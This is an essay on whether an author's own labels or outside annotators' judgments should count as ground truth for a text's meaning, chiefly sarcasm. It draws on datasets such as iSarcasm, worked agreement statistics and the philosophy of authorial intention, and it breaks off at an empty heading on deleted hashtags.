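# Author self-report versus outside annotators as the ground truth for what a text means

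## What is being labelled when people label a text's meaning?

Text annotation means attaching labels to pieces of writing, such as marking a film review as positive or a post as sarcastic. Machine-learning researchers need many such labels because they usually teach a program to make these distinctions by showing it thousands of examples that someone has already labelled. The program adjusts itself until its output matches the labels. The researchers then test it on examples they held back and count how often its output matches their labels. Researchers call the labels that serve as correct answers "ground truth".

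Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term "ground truth" to remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken at ground level, as opposed to interpretations of data gathered from afar. A stranger who reads a post and guesses what its writer had in mind is interpreting from afar, even if the resulting label is called ground truth. Högberg and colleagues argue that people build every ground truth through choices that later users often can't see. For example, the makers of a standard dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms classed every mushroom of unknown edibility as poisonous, and nobody can now tell from the data which ones those were. For texts, one such choice is whether to ask the writer or an outside annotator what the text means.

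Researchers use annotators because they don't already have the true value for every text. In its place they use "gold labels", often from experts, or the majority vote of several annotators, as *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes. They then mostly check agreement, meaning how often different annotators give the same label. Agreement is evidence that a procedure is reliable, so that repeating it would give similar results. It is poor evidence that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture what the researchers wanted to capture, because annotators can all share the same misunderstanding.

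Large language models now do much of the labelling, but researchers still mostly grade them against people. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) has language models judge whether a scientist cites an earlier paper in support or in contrast, and treats the majority view of three human readers as the correct answer. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how social scientists check such models, found that the most common method was comparison with a gold standard. The gold standard usually came from people, and several studies did not report how well those people agreed with each other.

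### Why strangers usually do the labelling

Most datasets begin with existing texts, such as posts or reviews, which researchers download long after they were written. By then the writer is identifiable only by a username, if at all. *You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021), a study of posts about bullying, calls contacting the original posters "nearly impossible and ethically questionable". Even a writer who replies may no longer know what they meant. *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents* (Ma, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes outside annotation as a logistical necessity because nobody can reconstruct the original viewpoint when the labelling happens afterwards.

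Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, show how hard it is to get sarcasm labels from the people who wrote the tweets. They advertised a survey on three crowdsourcing platforms, asking Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. One platform yielded no usable answers. Another, Amazon Mechanical Turk, stopped the job because collecting links to participants' personal tweets broke its rules. The survey produced 777 sarcastic tweets, a very small number for the field.

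Author labels become plentiful when a platform asks for them at the moment of posting. Users of Vent, a social network, tag each message with an emotion as they write it. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) uses 33 million of these messages, along with 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by readers in the GoEmotions dataset. Ma and colleagues, three of whom work for the company that runs a commercial chatbot, showed its users short pop-up questions about what they had just typed and gathered 185,548 answers in two months. So the shortage of author labels is due in large part to how researchers get their texts, but it still affects practice. Among the datasets covered by *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023), a review of machine detection of empathy, 13 used self-annotation and 30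 used third parties.

### The possible witnesses

People who label a text differ in how closely they were involved in it. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2020) separates these levels of involvement unusually clearly, though it uses speech and video instead of writing. In the study, 32 students debated in pairs for about ten minutes. The speakers themselves, their debate partners and outside observers then rated the speakers' emotions at five-second intervals through the footage.

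The speaker corresponds to the author of a text, the only person with direct access to what they felt. The partner corresponds to the target, the person a text is addressed to or is about. The target knows the history behind a remark and is affected by it, but has no direct access to the author's feelings. The observers correspond to outside annotators, who have only what is on the page or screen. Park and colleagues allow that emotions may have no ground truth, since even the person having them can misread them.

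A language model counts as an outside annotator. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models on people's social media posts, giving them the same screenshots that human annotators saw and matching instructions. A model can read far more posts than any person, but its labels are not always stable. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the wording of the prompt changed the labels. Harvey and colleagues point out that when researchers want to know what people prefer, a machine-generated answer fails regardless of its content, because no person gave it.

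### One post, four questions

Suppose a student posts "I love morning classes" at 7:40 on a Monday. Someone labelling the post's meaning could be trying to identify any of four things.

A label can record what the author meant. She meant the opposite of what she wrote, that morning classes are dreadful, so her text would be labelled "sarcastic" and her attitude to the classes would be labelled negative.

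Her mood was different from her attitude. She had got a seat on the bus, she was pleased with her joke, and she would have said she was amused if anyone had asked. Her amusement was a private state. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) traces this term in the field to the linguist Janyce Wiebe, who used it for opinions, beliefs and similar states that outsiders cannot observe or verify. The author alone therefore supplies two labels, negative for her attitude and positive for her mood.

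A label can also record what readers understood. Three annotators who have never met the author see her four words without context. Two take her for a cheerful early riser and one suspects sarcasm, so the perceived meaning, by majority, is "sincere".

Finally, a label could record the effect the post had. The author's flatmate, who talked her into the eight o'clock lecture, gets the joke at once and feels bad, so a label for whether the post hurt anyone would be "yes".

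The labels "sarcastic", "amused", "sincere" and "hurtful" can all be correct if each person is answering their own question. If the annotators are asked the author's question instead, two of the three get it wrong, though whether intention should settle what a text means is itself disputed. Even those wrong answers may not come from carelessness. Harvey and colleagues distinguish error from what they call impossibility, where the data do not contain enough information to fix the label. Four words are a fair example when annotators can't see the author's face and don't know the history behind them, and more diligent annotators would not help.

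In ordinary prose, too, readers can understand a text the same way but react to it differently. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) uses the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" as an example. Its writer was presumably a journalist with no stake in the result. Italian and French readers all understand who won, but they feel very differently about it.

EmoBank, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences, shows that who labels a text and what they are asked about it are independent choices. Buechel and Hahn had crowd workers rate every sentence twice, in separate tasks, once for the writer's emotion and once for the reader's. No writer took part, and workers in the reader task were asked to judge what an average reader would feel, so each rating was a guess about somebody else. The raters agreed slightly more on the reader question, where the average correlation between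 one rater and the pooled ratings was 0.63, against 0.61 for the writer question. Buechel and Hahn count this in favour of the reader's perspective. The higher agreement suggests that the reader question is easier to answer consistently, but it doesn't show whether the guesses about writers were correct.

Even when authors label their own texts, it is easy to confuse what they felt with what the text expresses. Li and colleagues set out to study authors' private states and had 123 people upload and label their own posts. But they asked these people to mark every emotion they believed the post expressed, and a person can express delight without feeling it. The resulting labels fall somewhere between what the authors felt and what they meant to convey.

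Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a piece of notation that helps here. Survey statisticians write an answer as a true value plus an error:

Y = μ + ε

When a survey asks a man how much television he watched yesterday, the true value, μ, is a fact about him. Chew and colleagues note that in machine learning, μ belongs instead to the text, and the annotator is only the instrument that measures it. An author who reports her own mood is like the survey respondent, giving a possibly faulty answer about herself, while an annotator who labels the same mood is estimating a value that belongs to another person. Chew and colleagues also allow a version in which μ differs from one annotator to the next. This is close to perspectivism, the view that differing labels should stay separate instead of being merged into one truth.

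### Scoring one set of labels against another

Researchers use a few standard scores to measure how closely outside annotators match authors. In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, the authors report that 20 were sarcastic, and an outside annotator flags 15.

| | Author: sarcastic | Author: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: sarcastic** | 12 | 3 |
| **Annotator: not sarcastic** | 8 | 77 |

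With the author's word as the truth, the 12 are true positives (TP), the 3 are false positives (FP) and the 8 are false negatives (FN), sarcastic posts that the annotator missed. Precision is the share of the annotator's "sarcastic" labels that are right, and recall is the share of the truly sarcastic posts that the annotator found:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 12 / 15 = 0.80

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 12 / 20 = 0.60

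The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.96 / 1.40 = 0.69

Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement between two sets of labels for the agreement expected by chance. The two sides agree on 12 + 77 posts, so observed agreement is 0.89. But because most posts are not sarcastic, two people who assigned labels at random, at the same rates as these two, would often agree. Both would say "sarcastic" with probability 0.15 × 0.20 and both would say "not" with probability 0.85 × 0.80, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.71.

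kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An annotator who marked every post "not sarcastic" would agree with the authors 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0. In *Citing Less Critically*, the better of the two models matched the human majority on 73% of 90 sentences. With three possible labels and 30 sentences for each, chance alone would produce agreement on about a third, so the kappa was 0.60. There is no settled threshold for a good kappa.

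If the annotator's labels are instead treated as the truth and the authors' labels are scored against them, precision becomes 0.60 and recall 0.80, but F1 is still 0.69 and kappa is still 0.62. F1 and kappa don't depend on which side is treated as correct. Researchers who report annotators' F1 against author reports have therefore assumed that the authors were right, and the score can't support that assumption. Li and colleagues state that they treat the authors' labels as the gold standard. That may be sensible for a question about feelings, but it is a poor choice for learning how readers took the post. If the authors and annotators were answering different questions, a low F1 partly reflects the difference between those questions rather than annotator error.

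### Hashtags as indirect testimony

Researchers can easily get something like an author's label without asking anyone, because many Twitter users mark their own sarcasm with #sarcasm and Reddit users do so with "/s". In this method, called distant supervision, researchers collect posts with the tag, delete the tag, and label the posts sarcastic, using random untagged posts as the non-sarcastic examples. Since the writer adds the tag, it indicates intended sarcasm, whereas hired annotators can only label perceived sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, found a hint of this difference in how detection models performed. Information about the author's earlier tweets gave state-of-the-art results on a tag-labelled dataset but not on a hand-labelled one.

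The #sarcasm tag is a crude signal. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy give the example of a tweet complaining that #sarcasm is annoying, which has the tag but isn't sarcastic. Sarcastic tweets without the tag, presumably the majority, are labelled non-sarcastic. In an older dataset that had both tags and annotators' labels, they found that annotators had judged 58% of the tagged tweets non-sarcastic. That figure doesn't show whether the tags or the annotators were wrong, especially as the annotators had seen the tweets with the tags removed. A writer may add #sarcasm because readers couldn't recognise the sarcasm from the words alone.

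In *Reactive Supervision*, Shmueli, Ku and Ray (2020) found a cleverer way to identify sarcasm. They searched Twitter for replies containing "being sarcastic" and followed each thread back to the tweet being discussed. "I was just being sarcastic" comes from the author and marks intended sarcasm. "Why are you being sarcastic?" comes from the person addressed, and "she was just being sarcastic" from a bystander, so both mark perceived sarcasm. The search collected 15,000 sarcastic tweets in 48 days. But people rarely explain sarcasm that others understood. Of the 10,300 tweets whose authors confirmed the sarcasm this way, 9,065 came with a reply from someone who had missed it. Hashtags probably over-represent sarcasm that writers feared readers would miss, and these replies probably over-represent sarcasm that someone did miss. Both methods capture little of the sarcasm that everyone understands.

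## Is a text's meaning what its author intended?

Philosophers and literary critics have argued since the 1940s about whether an author's intention determines what a text means, mostly with poems and conversations in mind. Three kinds of case show where they disagree.

One example comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. Humpty Dumpty says to Alice "There's glory for you!" and explains that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". Alice objects that the word doesn't mean that, and he answers that his words mean whatever he chooses. Another example is a slip, as when a man invites friends to dinner and types "Tuesday" when he had Thursday in mind. A third is irony that no reader could detect. Suppose the student who wrote "I love morning classes" had posted it from a new anonymous account, with no time stamp and no followers who know how she feels about mornings.

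### Grice on what a speaker means

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor may be mistaken and the bus may have empty seats. Unlike the spots, the rings come from a person who meant something by them. Grice calls this second kind nonnatural meaning and asks what a person must intend in order to mean something by an "utterance", a term he uses to include gestures and drawings.

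Meaning something takes more than intending an audience to believe it. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder to mislead the detective intends the detective to believe something, but he hasn't meant anything by the handkerchief. So Grice adds that the person must want the audience to recognise the intention. This is still too weak. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. He has openly let her know that John is dead, but he hasn't told her so.

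Grice finds the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Suppose someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X will become suspicious whatever he thinks the person was up to, and he would have become suspicious if he had found the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene works differently. It tells Mr X something only if he takes the artist to be informing him and not just doodling. To mean something, then, a speaker must intend:

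1. that the audience should respond in some way, for example by believing something;
2. that the audience should recognise intention 1;
3. that this recognition should be part of the audience's reason for responding.

For Grice, recognising the speaker's intention must give the audience a reason to respond. He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as a request to blush. He argues that the grunt means nothing, because recognising the request merely causes the blush. Grice also counts only the primary intention. If the student hoped that her joke, once understood, would make a flatmate feel guilty, the guilt was an effect she wanted but not part of what she meant.

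Grice distinguishes what a speaker means on one occasion from what the words mean in general. As a first approximation, he derives general meaning from what people usually intend when they use the words. In practice, he says, we assume that people mean what their words normally convey unless we have good reason to think otherwise, and we use context to settle doubts. For example, someone who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. Sometimes we ask the speaker afterwards, but Grice points out that the answer may not come from memory. When a philosopher explains an unclear passage in his own work, his answer may be "more like a decision" about how to take what he wrote. Some author reports collected long after the writing may well be decisions of this kind.

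### Can a speaker mean what nobody could understand?

Grice thinks that a speaker who relies on having an intention recognized must assume there is some chance that it will be. Humpty Dumpty doesn't assume this, since he tells Alice that of course she doesn't know what he means until he explains. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, concludes that Humpty cannot have meant what he says he meant. Davidson contrasts Humpty with the philosopher Keith Donnellan, whom a critic had accused of sharing Humpty's theory. Donnellan answered that nobody can intend to achieve something by means they believe cannot work. He added that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him, because they had the background that Alice lacked.

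Devitt (2020), in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, rejects any such limit on what a speaker can intend to communicate. If Devitt is right, Humpty's failure to be understood is no reason to deny that he meant what he says he meant.

Under this condition, what the anonymous student meant depends on whether she expected readers to notice the irony. If she did and misjudged them, she meant that morning classes are dreadful but failed to get it across. If she knew that nobody could notice, then on Grice's analysis she communicated nothing ironic, even if she privately intended a joke. In either case she would tick "sarcastic" on a form, so a researcher who wanted to tell the two cases apart would also have to ask whether she expected anyone to notice.

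Slips are easier for Grice's account to explain, because the speaker does expect to be understood. The host who typed "Tuesday" meant Thursday, though his friends have no way of knowing. In many other slips, the audience does recover the intended meaning. Davidson's title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her hearers understand her because the usual reading is absurd and the right words sound similar.

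Davidson distinguishes a hearer's "prior theory", how they are prepared to interpret a speaker's words, from their "passing theory", how they actually interpret them on a particular occasion. Communication succeeds when the speaker's and hearer's passing theories match. Davidson concludes that "epitaphs" literally meant epithets when Mrs Malaprop said it. But on his account, an ironist's words keep their ordinary meaning, and she uses them to convey something else.

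### Making the author the standard

Grice analysed what people mean. The claim that a text means what its author meant goes further. Philosophers of art call that position actual intentionalism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, by Szu-Yen Lin, distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of it.

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels defended the absolute version in the 1980s. They imagined people walking on a beach who see a wave recede and leave a poem in the sand. The walkers either suppose that somebody wrote it or decide that the marks are an accident and only look like language. Knapp and Michaels concluded that a text's meaning and its author's intended meaning are the same thing, so no theory is needed to connect them. On this view, the dinner invitation means Thursday and the anonymous post is ironic.

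Lin replies that the beach example may show that marks need an author to mean anything at all, but not that they mean whatever the author intended. If they did, Humpty Dumpty would be right that "glory" meant a knock-down argument. Some absolute intentionalists accept this result. Puolakka reports that one of them, William Irwin, says that if Humpty had that intention, his utterance did mean that. This answer is consistent, but it means Alice can learn what a sentence meant only from Humpty's word.

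The literary scholar E. D. Hirsch gave a more cautious defence. He objected to critics who treated the author's mind as irrelevant, arguing that a text cut off from its author can often have several meanings, with no way to decide between them (Nagao 1991, *On Authorial Intention*). In *The Aims of Interpretation*, Hirsch separates a text's meaning from its "significance", which is the relation of that meaning to something beyond it, such as another reader's mind or a later period's values. A reader who finds an old joke distasteful may have understood it exactly as its author did, but the joke's significance has changed.

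Hirsch thinks that readers ought to try to recover the author's meaning and that they can succeed. He does not claim that the text itself forces them to defer to the author. Readers choose a standard of interpretation, and he regards that choice as an ethical one.

On Lin's account, Hirsch also requires that the words be able to bear the intended meaning; otherwise the text is meaningless. This handles the "glory" case, but it would also make the dinner invitation meaningless, even though every guest understands it and arrives on Tuesday. Moderate intentionalists avoid this by letting convention and context determine the meaning when the author's intention fails, so the invitation means Tuesday.

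Irony is a problem for Hirsch's version. If the meanings a sentence can bear always include the opposite of its literal meaning, then any sentence is ironic whenever its author wants it to be, which brings back Humpty Dumpty's view that words mean whatever the speaker chooses. If they never include the opposite, irony is impossible. The sensible reply is that context can make the opposite reading available. If someone complains about lectures and ten minutes later posts "I love morning classes", the earlier post provides that context, but an anonymous account with no history provides none.

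The moderate position seems to make asking the author unnecessary, because we must already know what the text means to tell whether the author's intention succeeded. Moderate intentionalists answer that a text often leaves several readings open, and the author's intention determines which one is correct. Some require only that the intention fit well with the rest of the text. If Agatha Christie had announced that Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise, nothing in the novels would contradict her, but the claim has so little to do with the stories that it wouldn't become part of their meaning. Others require that a well-informed audience would be likely to grasp the intended reading, which is a demanding test for an author's report because readers must then support the report.

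### Leaving the author out

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1954, first published in 1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that critics should not consult authors at all. If a poet did what he intended, the poem shows it, and if he failed, his letters and diaries are evidence of an intention that is not in the poem. The poem "belongs to the public" because it is made of language, which is public property.

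Wimsatt and Beardsley's best-known example is T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", which has a line about mermaids singing that resembles one by John Donne. Eliot was alive when they wrote, so a critic could have written to ask him whether he had Donne in mind. Wimsatt and Beardsley say that even a clear answer would have nothing to do with the poem, and that critics do not settle such questions by "consulting the oracle".

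Wimsatt and Beardsley also show how knowledge of an author can mislead a reader. Donne wrote that the "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear. One critic, knowing of Donne's interest in the new astronomy, took this to mean the earth's motion around the sun. But in the poem, people reckon afterwards what the movement "did and meant". Wimsatt and Beardsley point out that this fits an earthquake better than the earth's orbit, which is smooth and never stops.

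By this standard, the "glory" sentence is about glory, the invitation is for Tuesday and the anonymous student loves morning classes. The last verdict raises the problem of irony. Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* appeared to call for harsh treatment of religious nonconformists, and many readers took it at face value when it was published. Hirsch argued that only Defoe's intention could make it ironic. Beardsley replied that irony must offer readers some possibility of understanding it, and that if an author cannot imagine anyone taking a work ironically, we have no reason to call it ironic.

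This is close to Grice's condition, and it seems right about the anonymous post, but it doesn't show that the text alone is enough, because the clues to irony often lie outside the text. Beardsley also thought that close attention to how a work's parts fit together would usually leave one correct reading. That is plausible for a long poem, but less so for a four-word post, which has very few parts to compare.

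The most important point in the essay for labelling is an aside in which Wimsatt and Beardsley say that poetry differs from "practical messages", which succeed if and only if we correctly infer the intention. Most posts, reviews and requests to a chatbot are practical messages. Beardsley later argued that an utterer's intention doesn't determine meaning in non-fiction either, but Lin notes that by treating non-fiction as genuine speech acts, he allowed context a role in its meaning. The essay's argument about poems like "Prufrock" gives researchers little support for ignoring what the writer of a tweet meant.

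Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He argued that giving a text an author limits its meaning, and that whatever unity a text has lies with its reader. If so, one reader could find the student's post sincere and another could find it ironic, and neither could be corrected, so a researcher would have no errors to count. Hirsch counters this sort of view with a story about a theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible, then told Hirsch that he had misinterpreted the theorist's writings. A follower of Barthes could reply that the essay concerns only writing that no longer aims to act directly on the world, whereas a complaint about being misread does aim to. But if the essay is limited in this way, it again leaves out most of the texts that people are paid to label.

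### What an informed reader would conclude

Even critics who claimed to ignore authors used what they knew about them. Nagao discusses A. E. Housman's poem "1887", which the journalist Frank Harris praised for mocking patriotism. Housman angrily denied any mockery. Wimsatt set the denial aside because Housman made it later and under provocation, and because it conflicted with the poem's details and the scepticism of his other work. Nagao observes that Wimsatt was still considering Housman's intention, but preferred one kind of evidence about it to another.

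Hypothetical intentionalists turn that practice into a theory. They hold that a text's meaning is an appropriate audience's best hypothesis about what its author intended, given the public evidence from the time of writing. In 1979 William Tolhurst proposed that the right audience was the one the author had in mind. The problem is that if an author wrote for a few friends who shared a private code, the code would determine the text's meaning. Jerrold Levinson instead proposed an ideal audience that knows the public facts about the author and the work. Such readers would take Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which suggests that the Irish poor sell their children as food, to be a satire on heartlessness towards the poor.

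Levinson's audience would understand Mrs Malaprop. It would take the invitation to be for Tuesday, unless the host was known to hold his dinners on Thursdays, and it would take the anonymous post as sincere. It would not take "glory" to mean "a knock-down argument". These are sensible interpretations of what each person made public.

The obvious objection is that a newly found diary could prove the informed readers' best guess wrong and show that the author intended something else that fits the text well. It would then seem perverse to stick with the guess. Levinson replies that the diary would correct our view of the utterer's meaning, which is what the author meant. The utterance's meaning would still be what the audience had good reason to conclude.

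Critics also complain that the line between public and private evidence is blurred. Levinson answers that public evidence covers what the author appears to have wanted the audience to know about how the work came to be written, so a private remark doesn't become public evidence just because someone prints it later.

The dispute continues. Stecker and Davies (2010) argue in *The Hypothetical Intentionalist's Dilemma* that Levinson's replies to such criticisms fail. Hulbert's *In Defence of Moderate Actual Intentionalism* finds that earlier test cases did not decide the matter for either side, and offers two new ones in favour of the actual author's intentions. *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism* (2025) defends Levinson, including his exclusion of authors' statements about their intentions, but concedes that his theory has difficulty with what is true in a fiction.

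### Two things to measure

The diary looks like a problem only if a text has a single meaning that both the diary and the informed audience are supposed to identify. A researcher building a dataset doesn't have to assume that. In the dinner case, the host meant Thursday but the invitation said Tuesday, and a table could record both facts in separate columns. It could also record that the student who overestimated her readers meant her post ironically, but that the post was sincere as published.

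The two columns need different sources of evidence. For speaker meaning, the natural source is the author. Davidson argues in another essay that speakers can be presumed to know what they mean, because an interpreter has to infer what a speaker's words mean and the speaker ordinarily doesn't. This argument doesn't rely on any special power of introspection. He allows that speakers can be wrong, and authors can also misremember or lie.

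For public meaning, Wimsatt and Beardsley would accept any competent reader of the language, while Levinson would want an informed one. The difference is large in annotation, where a crowd worker who sees four words without the thread, the date or the account is competent but uninformed. Three such workers can agree and still get the public meaning wrong, because public meaning is a standard that actual readers may fail to meet. A majority vote summarises perceived meanings, which are only what particular readers took the text to mean. It is good evidence of public meaning only if the voters had the same evidence as an informed reader.

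Wimsatt and Beardsley argued that the notes Eliot printed with *The Waste Land* should be judged like any other part of the composition. By the same reasoning, #sarcasm is part of the tweet. Distant supervision uses the hashtag as the author's label. Researchers who delete it before showing the tweet to annotators are asking about a text the author didn't publish, and an annotator who answers "sincere" may be reading the altered version correctly. On Levinson's view, however, a later reply such as "I was just being sarcastic" would not change the public meaning of the original tweet.

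Even with separate columns, Davidson and Devitt would disagree about what to enter under speaker meaning for "glory". Someone also has to decide which column a program should learn from, and Hirsch's point that this choice is an ethical one seems right. A friend who wants to give the student a kind answer needs to know what she meant, while a court or a content moderator may have reasons to go by what she published.

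## How often do readers miss sarcasm, or see sarcasm nobody intended?

To count readers' mistakes about sarcasm, researchers need two labels for every text, one from the author and one from strangers. Most sarcasm datasets have only one. Oprea and Magdy gathered both for part of iSarcasm, their collection of tweets labelled by the people who wrote them.

Oprea and Magdy asked each person who took their survey for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets, an explanation of why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and a rewrite of it that made the same point plainly. One person had thanked somebody for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh, and explained that the author at the signing had berated them for supposedly lying about a flight to Singapore straight afterwards. Oprea and Magdy asked for explanations so that people wouldn't convince themselves an old tweet was sarcastic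 just because they needed one for the survey. They also refused tweets less than 48 hours old and threw out surveys completed in under three minutes.

### Strangers against authors

Oprea and Magdy hired three annotators for each tweet in a test portion and took the majority vote. All the annotators were of the same gender and from the same country, because earlier studies had found that both affect what people count as sarcasm. Of the writers, 56% were from the UK and 41% from the US, so the annotators must have judged many tweets by people from another country.

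| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Author: sarcastic** | 61 | 26 |
| **Author: not sarcastic** | 50 | 322 |

The annotators missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, or 30%. They also called 111 tweets sarcastic, and the authors of 50 of those (45%) had offered them as examples of tweets that weren't. With the authors' word as the truth:

precision = 61 / (61 + 50) = 0.55

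recall = 61 / (61 + 26) = 0.70

F1 = 2 × 0.55 × 0.70 / (0.55 + 0.70) = 0.616

Authors and outside annotators agreed on 383 of the 459 tweets, or 83%, but an annotator who called every tweet non-sarcastic would have reached 81%. Chance agreement at these rates is 0.66, so kappa is (0.834 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660), or about 0.51.

The annotators agreed with each other even less, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair. The majority vote would be expected to agree better with the authors, because voting cancels out some individual errors. But the annotators still agreed with each other more than they would have if the author's intention were all that their judgments had in common. Suppose three equally good annotators each picked up on that intention and made independent errors. To produce the majority votes in the table, each would have to spot about 64% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly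 flag about 23% of the others. Any two of them would then have a kappa of only about 0.12. The real figure is three times as high, so the annotators' mistakes can't all have been random, and they must have shared some of them. Some tweets look sarcastic to strangers whatever the author meant, and some sarcastic tweets look sincere to nearly everybody.

Oprea and Magdy conclude that outside annotation of sarcasm "should not be trusted". That goes too far for researchers who want to measure perceived sarcasm, but a dataset with nearly half of its "sarcastic" labels wrong is a seriously flawed record of what authors meant.

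### When sarcasm is rare

Sarcasm made up 19% of the tweets in the table, mostly because the survey asked for one sarcastic tweet in every four. It is probably rarer in ordinary conversation. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) cites earlier estimates of 8% to 12%.

This matters because precision depends on how common sarcasm is, even if readers are just as good at spotting it. If 5% of 10,000 posts were sarcastic, annotators with the same recall as before would find 351 of the 500 sarcastic posts. At the table's false-alarm rate of 13.4%, they would also wrongly flag 1,277 of the other 9,500.

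precision = 351 / (351 + 1,277) = 0.22

Almost four in five of the posts annotators called sarcastic would be sincere, and F1 would fall from 0.62 to 0.33. If 10% of posts were sarcastic, precision would be 0.37. These figures assume that annotators would keep flagging at the same rate when sarcasm was scarce, but they might become more cautious. Even so, the precision of 0.55 from iSarcasm doesn't apply to a random sample of posts.

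### A repeat with five annotators

In 2022 Oprea, Magdy and others ran iSarcasmEval, a competition on author-labelled sarcasm. Its English test had 1,400 texts, 200 of them sarcastic (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022, *SemEval-2022 Task 6*). The survey platform no longer let the organisers collect participants' tweets, so people wrote the test texts on request. Forty-three teams entered programs for this test, and the best program reached an F1 of 0.605.

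In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) then had five native speakers label each of the same texts. The annotators first had to pass a check on some easy examples. Their majority vote had an F1 of 0.613, almost exactly the figure from iSarcasm. The majority missed 39 of the 200 sarcastic texts and saw sarcasm in 164 of the other 1,200. Individual annotators averaged only 0.523, so a dataset with one annotator per text would be noticeably worse.

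The same annotators were much better at an easier task. When shown a sarcastic text beside its author's plain rewrite, they picked out the sarcastic one 97% of the time by majority vote and 82% individually. People can evidently recognise what sarcasm looks like, but deciding whether a lone sentence is sarcastic is harder because a sincere person could often have written it. One sarcastic writer claimed to be really happy that the weather had stayed like this all weekend, and the annotators, who didn't know what the weather had been, believed it.

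Some texts may be neither clearly sarcastic nor clearly sincere. Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, discuss a forum post claiming that activists wanted to make homosexuality seem normal. Someone replied, "And this is a bad thing?" None of the six original annotators thought the reply was sarcastic, but when the researchers collected 25 annotations, 13 labelled it sarcastic. The researchers suggest that the writer may have been ambiguous on purpose. If so, even the writer couldn't label the reply accurately on a form that offers only "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic".

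### How much of the label is the author's own?

An outsider had already checked the author labels in iSarcasm. A trained linguist read every sarcastic tweet together with its author's explanation and rewrite, and marked it invalid if the explanation was unclear or unjustified. Oprea and Magdy dropped the invalid tweets. Of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets collected, 777 passed this and the other checks. Oprea and Magdy don't say how many the linguist rejected, but it was probably most of the 459 that were removed. Discarding whole surveys would have removed three non-sarcastic tweets for every sarcastic one, yet only one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets was removed.

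Some of the rejected tweets may have come from people who answered carelessly or made something up to get paid. But if the linguist also rejected sarcasm that outsiders couldn't follow even with an explanation, iSarcasm is missing the tweets readers would have found hardest, and 30% understates how often readers miss sarcasm.

For the Arabic data in iSarcasmEval, Abu Farha and colleagues paid people to write sarcastic sentences and collected about 2,000. After reading them, they decided that a large portion were "not truly sarcastic", and they hired native speakers of each dialect to check them. So outsiders overruled people who had written sentences specifically to be sarcastic. The outsiders may have been right, since crowd workers don't always try very hard, but overruling the writers is awkward for a dataset whose selling point is that authors know best whether they are being sarcastic.

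The non-sarcastic labels received less scrutiny. In iSarcasm, nobody had to explain why a tweet wasn't sarcastic, so the 50 false alarms depend on unchecked labels. One text in the iSarcasmEval test reads, "Today, I lost a follower because I said I was unwell. Dontcha love Twitter." It is labeled "not sarcastic", but the annotators and the best program both called it sarcastic, and most English speakers would surely agree.

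People also use the word "sarcasm" differently. The linguist sorted the 777 sarcastic tweets into types, and only 324 were sarcasm in the narrow sense of contradicting the facts in order to criticise someone. Another 245 were irony without an obvious victim, and the rest included satire, exaggeration and rhetorical questions. One person wrote that the worst part of giving up cigarettes was meeting old schoolmates at a vape shop, which the linguist classed as overstatement. A reader could see that the writer was exaggerating for comic effect, not call it sarcasm, and be counted as having missed the sarcasm despite understanding the tweet. An F1 of 0.616 therefore reflects both misunderstandings and disagreements about the word, and nobody has worked out the proportions.

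### What deleted hashtags can show

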